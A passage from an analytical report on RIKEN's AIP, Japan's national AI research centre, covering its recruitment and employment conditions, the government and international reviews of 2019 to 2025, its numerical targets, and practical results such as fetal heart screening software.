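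AIP relied heavily on recruits from abroad. In December 2023, about 55 of its full-time researchers, or 40 per cent, were foreign. This is partly a success, and Sugiyama listed AIP's appeal to talented young researchers overseas, mainly in Asia, as one of its strengths. It may also reflect a lack of Japanese candidates. A few months earlier, AIP's international Advisory Council had pointed to a shortage of Japanese doctoral students in computer science.

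AIP has not published how many of the 224 people who left were Japanese, or how many stayed in Japan. If they had the same mix of nationalities as the staff in December 2023, about 90 were foreign. Some of those 90 probably took jobs in Japan, in which case the country gained researchers educated abroad. Others went home or to a third country, and Japan kept at most a research contact with them.

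A country can also train many researchers who then work elsewhere. In February 2025 the newspaper Nikkei wrote in a headline that the key people behind America's dominance in AI research had graduated from Chinese universities. RIKEN AIP lists the article among its media coverage. Japan therefore has to persuade good researchers to stay or come, as well as train them.

AIP's jobs are still temporary. RIKEN AIP's *Seeking a Postdoctoral Researcher (26-209)* (2026), from May 2026, advertises a fixed-term position in Ichiro Takeuchi's team, paying at least 382,610 yen a month, or about 4.6 million yen a year, with the option to work from home anywhere in Japan. Before the project began, the government's review had called for better employment conditions to attract good researchers. In its 2022 reply, MEXT pointed to the number of researchers AIP had recruited and AIP's agreements with foreign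 institutions, but did not mention pay or contracts.

Sugiyama's plans from 2024 included more stable jobs. He also wanted to hire more students, support them financially from the master's level, help company employees earn doctorates, and share researchers with foreign universities and companies through joint appointments. The Information Committee wanted undergraduates to be able to join AIP's research too.

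To reach future researchers earlier, AIP has run programmes since 2021 for girls and young women from junior high school to university. Only 22 per cent of its full-time researchers were women in December 2023. In FY2024 it held three online seminars for schoolgirls and a three-day summer camp for women studying mathematics and information science. Any effect on the supply of researchers will be slow, because a 15-year-old who attended in 2021 would normally finish a doctorate in about 2033.

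## What the official and international reviews concluded

All the bodies that reviewed AIP between 2019 and 2025 judged it favourably. The reviewers relied heavily on evidence from AIP or RIKEN, and some had ties to the centre, so their criticisms are often more informative than their grades.

### The 2020 interim evaluation

The Information Committee reviewed AIP in the first half of 2020. Six of its 22 members took no part because they had an interest in the outcome, according to the committee's evaluation. One was Naonori Ueda, AIP's deputy director. An organisation chart published by MEXT shows that Kentaro Inui and Koji Tsuda led AIP teams and that Masaru Kitsuregawa was a special adviser to the centre.

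Shojiro Nishio, the president of Osaka University, chaired the remaining 16 members. Most were academics, with a few from companies such as SoftBank and NTT Advanced Technology. At least five worked at universities where AIP has had sites. The recusals dealt with personal conflicts of interest, but some members' employers still stood to gain from the project.

The committee heard a presentation from AIP in May, finalized its review by correspondence in June, and sent it to a higher ministry committee, which confirmed it in July. The first committee gave "high" ratings to Japan's need for the project, the project's effectiveness and AIP's efficiency in running it. It chose "continue" over "stop" and "change direction". It was particularly impressed by how quickly AIP had built a national network of researchers.

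The committee also cited a May 2019 review by the AIP Advisory Council, the panel of Japanese and foreign experts that RIKEN invites to assess the centre. The council found AIP's research up to international standard. It advised AIP to concentrate on its most important work and get its three groups to collaborate more.

The committee was much more critical in the advice attached to the 2020 decision. It said that AIP had no clear overall vision, seemed to treat anything related to AI as its subject, and could look like a collection of independent researchers. It wanted AIP to specify, for example, which technology it meant to lead the world in. It also feared that spreading a limited budget over many topics would leave each one short of researchers and data.

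The committee's last main criticism was that AIP relied too much on counts of papers and conference acceptances. It warned that these counts could miss what the country wanted from AIP. It accepted some responsibility for the problem, saying that finding better measures was the evaluators' job.

### AIP's replies

In February 2022 MEXT published AIP's replies alongside the committee's points. AIP now had a written vision: to explain the principles of machine learning, help solve social problems with new AI technology, and build a world-class research centre for AI that everyone can trust. Its goals for FY2025 included machine learning that works without large amounts of good training data, and original theory that would let AIP take the lead internationally.

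The goal about training data is at least specific to one speciality. But the vision as a whole covers nearly everything AIP was already doing, and its research goals include no numerical targets, so a later reviewer would find it hard to judge whether AIP had met them.

The reply was more concrete about teams. AIP had merged small teams and teams whose subjects had become similar, and it had reorganised its work on law and society. Sugiyama's figures below show the extent of these changes. The last column is the centre's initial budget divided by its number of teams.

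| Fiscal year | Teams | Budget per team (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 52 | 59 |
| 2021 | 43 | 76 |
| 2022 | 35 | 93 |
| 2025 | 46 | 61 |

The last figure is only roughly comparable with the others, but most of the consolidation had been reversed by the end of the project. In FY2025, AIP had 24 applied teams, as many as before the evaluation, and a smaller total budget. The new teams may have been worthwhile, but the committee's concern about spreading money across too many teams applied almost as well in 2025 as in 2020.

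AIP defended paper counts as a reasonable measure of basic research and pointed to other indicators, such as its progress on tasks in the government's AI strategy. It was on schedule with 21 of its 25 tasks, or 84 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the government as a whole. AIP reported that all six tasks concerning core research were on schedule. The government did not publish progress on each of those tasks, so outsiders had to rely on AIP's account.

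The committee had also asked AIP to work on the Covid-19 pandemic. AIP ran 12 projects, including a search system for scientific papers about the virus, according to Sugiyama.

### CSTI reviews the review

From December 2021, CSTI, the cabinet-level council, stopped conducting its own midpoint evaluations of large projects and instead checked the responsible ministry's evaluation. AIP was the first project reviewed under the new rules, according to MEXT's *Report on CSTI's Interim Evaluation of the AIP Project* (2022). CSTI's approval in March 2022 was therefore based on a check of the ministry's evaluation rather than an independent evaluation of the centre's research.

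A CSTI working group questioned MEXT officials in February, and CSTI's expert panel on evaluation then finalized a draft for the full council. CSTI approved of MEXT's evaluation methods, partly because the evaluators were information science specialists who had been briefed beforehand. However, CSTI found it "somewhat unclear" whether they had judged AIP objectively against each criterion.

The panel's detailed comments, which CSTI (2022) attached to the draft, were sharper. The 2020 evaluation had argued that AIP was needed partly because government strategy called AI important. The panel replied that this did not justify any particular research programme. It accepted that individual AIP projects had produced excellent results, but wanted evidence that the centre had strengthened Japanese research as a whole. It also asked how Japan, as a latecomer, could hope to lead against the US and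 China.

The panel also noted that the 2020 evaluation had assessed AIP's recruitment but apparently not the better employment conditions called for before the project began. It urged MEXT to keep pointing out weaknesses frankly instead of using evaluations to justify its projects.

MEXT promised to look for better indicators and asked the Information Committee to help choose them. But the first indicator MEXT suggested was the number of papers at leading conferences, the kind of measure the committee had complained about. Its other suggestions included the numbers of interns, student researchers, awards and press releases.

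All of these measure AIP's own work, but CSTI had asked what AIP did for Japan, which is much harder to measure. Comparing Japan's share of papers at the main conferences before and after AIP opened would have been a better start, although other things also affect that share.

### The Advisory Council of 2023

The AIP Advisory Council met for the second time from 23 to 25 May 2023. Its chair was Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin, who is known for work on kernel methods and deep learning. Five of the other eight members also worked outside Japan, at Northeastern University, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Edinburgh, South Korea's KAIST and Nanjing University.

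This panel was more independent of the Japanese government than the earlier ones and had more expertise in AIP's field. It was not fully independent, since RIKEN chose the members and AIP had held joint workshops with the Alan Turing Institute in 2019 and 2021. Two Japanese members came from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which run Japan's other two national AI centres. They knew the field well but were also AIP's official partners.

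According to findings reproduced in Sugiyama's slides, the council called AIP "a world-renowned center" and each of its three groups world-class. It also credited AIP with work that supported and explained recent breakthroughs in deep learning, citing key ingredients of the transformer as an example. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and AIP's contribution was mainly to prove why it works well.

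The council found four weaknesses:

- AIP had no clear communication strategy and no specialists to run one.
- Japan had too few doctoral students in computer science.
- AIP could not point to clear examples of start-up companies.
- Excellent researchers had no clear path to a permanent post.

In May 2022, MEXT had already listed hiring permanent PIs, through international advertisements, among AIP's tasks. A year later, the council still saw no clear path for AIP's existing researchers.

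The council's first recommendation was to make AIP permanent, fund it from RIKEN's operating budget, and keep it as a standalone centre. The council warned that AIP would otherwise lose talented people and struggle to recover.

The demand for a standalone centre was partly a response to TRIP, a programme RIKEN was building to link the data, computers and research of its centres. AI was an obvious tool for this, and the council supported such links and wanted extra money for them. But it argued that RIKEN also needed a centre that studied AI itself, because applying existing technology to other sciences would not be enough. Other recommendations included competitive pay (including for doctoral students), help with childcare and housing, and a larger role for AIP in advising the government on regulation.

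AIP's response was mixed. Sugiyama's 2024 plans for a successor project, "Advanced AIP", responded to the call for stable jobs. The centre has outlasted the original project and still has its own director, so RIKEN did not absorb it into TRIP. Communication improved modestly, with AIP's YouTube channel growing from about 250 videos and 1,700 subscribers in early 2024 to 400 and 2,300 in May 2026. Sugiyama's ten-year report, also from May 2026, still names no start-up founded on AIP's research.

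### The grades for RIKEN

The RIKEN Advisory Council, an international panel that reviews the whole institute, also met in FY2023. According to the science minister's evaluation of RIKEN for FY2024, RIKEN used the council's advice, along with advice from the centres' own councils, to design TRIP and its new research structure.

The minister grades RIKEN on a five-step scale from S, the highest, to D. In 2025 the minister gave the institute an overall A for FY2018 to FY2024. AIP has no grade of its own in the summary of results. It shares an item with nine other research fields, including brain science and quantum computing, and that item received an S in each of the seven years.

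The minister praised AIP's algorithms and theory, and an earthquake simulation that was the first of its scale and accuracy. The simulation used all of RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer and ran 7.3 million parallel processes. According to Ueda's slides on AIP's applied research, its performance was 1,070 times that achieved on the earlier K computer.

The evaluation calls AIP's results "especially outstanding", a phrase taken from the official definition of an S grade and applied to all ten fields. The grade therefore can't be used to compare AIP with RIKEN's other centres or with foreign ones. The ministry's advisers were more cautious about RIKEN as a whole, telling the minister in 2025 that its results were very strong but its share of citations still had room to grow by world standards.

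### Targets for practical use

The government's annual spending reviews set AIP numerical targets. MEXT listed how the centre was doing halfway through the project:

| Measure | FY2020 target | FY2020 result | FY2025 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in real-world trials | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Papers and presentations | 1,100 | 459 | 1,500 |
| Institutions in joint research | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Patents, running total | 14 | 24 | 18 |
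| Spin-out companies | 0 | 0 | – |

The pandemic explains much of the shortfall in papers and presentations, because conferences cancelled their meetings. The patent figure of 24 is weaker than it looks. It must be mostly applications, because AIP's replies list only one granted patent by FY2020. MEXT also tracked how many "next-generation" AI technologies AIP had developed, and both the target and the result were zero every year to FY2020. Yet in 2020 the Information Committee cited the goal of developing several such technologies as an example of the ambition it wanted.

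Sugiyama's ten-year report gives no final number of real-world trials. It and other AIP documents do, however, describe at least six results that reached practical use:

- software that helps doctors check a fetus's heart
- software for finding lesions during a colonoscopy, which the government has approved as a medical device
- automatic marking of written exam answers, on sale since 2021 with the cram school Yoyogi Seminar
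- a system that lets people control their own personal data, which Saitama prefecture's education office used from FY2020 to FY2023
- a model of drivers' accident risk, used by the insurer Sompo Japan
- a method for cleaning up measurements of water vapour, used at the Meteorological Research Institute

If MEXT counts each of these as a trial, AIP completed more than half of its target of ten. It may well have reached ten, since this list leaves out projects that ended at the trial stage. In one such project, AIP sent conversation robots to the homes of healthy older people to see whether asking the robot questions would help their thinking. The effect on verbal fluency was not statistically significant.

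The fetal heart system, which Fujitsu now sells, is the best-documented success. In 2020 the Information Committee mentioned an early version as a promising result of work with companies. During an ultrasound scan, the software looks for 18 parts of the heart and blood vessels and draws a coloured frame around each one it recognises as normal, so the doctor knows to look again at any part without a frame.

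Ueda's slides report a test in which doctors judged recordings with and without the software. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal hearts that the doctors called abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal hearts that they called normal.

| Doctors | Sensitivity alone | With AI | Specificity alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 78.5% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| Trainees | 63.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% | 89.3% |
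| All | 73.6% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 86.5% |

About one baby in a hundred has a heart defect. Among 1,000 pregnancies, 10 would then involve an abnormal heart and 990 a normal one. At the rates for all doctors, the number of abnormal hearts found would rise from 7.4 to 7.8, while the number of false alarms would fall from

990 × 0.209 = 207 to 990 × 0.135 = 134.

In ordinary screening, the main benefit would therefore be fewer worried parents and fewer unnecessary follow-up examinations. Trainees with the software still missed more abnormal hearts than specialists without it. Doctors may perform differently in a clinic than in a test, and the slides do not give the number of doctors or recordings. But the regulator had to decide whether the product was fit for medical use and had no stake in AIP's future, so its approval is some of the most independent evidence that AIP's research was useful.

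### New groups and the final evaluation

RIKEN reorganised AIP into three groups in April 2026, along the lines Sugiyama had proposed two years earlier. Sugiyama's Mathematical Intelligence group has 17 teams and units and continues the work on theory. Ueda's Domain Intelligence group has 14 teams that develop AI for fields such as medicine, chemistry and astronomy. One of its aims is to build scientific laws into models so that they do not make predictions that look accurate but contradict known physics. Tatsuya Harada's Physical Intelligence group has seven teams and works largely on robots. Sugiyama justified this group by citing Japan's labour shortage and ageing population.

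The new structure has 38 teams and units, down from 46, and divides the work more clearly than in 2020. But it ended the AI in Society group, three years after the Advisory Council had called the combination of basic research, applications and work on society "unique and necessary". Teams on economics, privacy, security and AI safety remain in the other groups. None of the 38 has ethics or law in its name, although AIP treats trustworthiness as a task for all three groups. This will make it harder for AIP to take the larger role in regulation that the council recommended.

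In FY2022 MEXT funded AIP through a separate subsidy, but the centre's draft budget for FY2026 includes a share of RIKEN's general operating grant. Some of AIP's money now seems to come from the more permanent source that the council wanted. The end of the project did not cause this change, because the FY2025 figure also included a share of the grant. Sugiyama's ten-year report does not explain the centre's new funding or how long it will last.

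CSTI scheduled the final evaluation for 2026. The Information Committee was to judge first, and the higher ministry committee was then to confirm the result. Sugiyama presented his report to the Information Committee on 12 May. In 2020 the committee reached its verdict about a month after hearing from AIP, but Sugiyama's report does not include a verdict or a date for one.

The report mainly lists achievements and plans, and does not compare AIP's results with the FY2025 targets. To judge the project independently, the committee would need the missing figures, such as the number of real-world trials, and would again have to exclude members with a stake in AIP. It would also need an answer to CSTI's 2022 question about what the centre had done for Japanese research as a whole.
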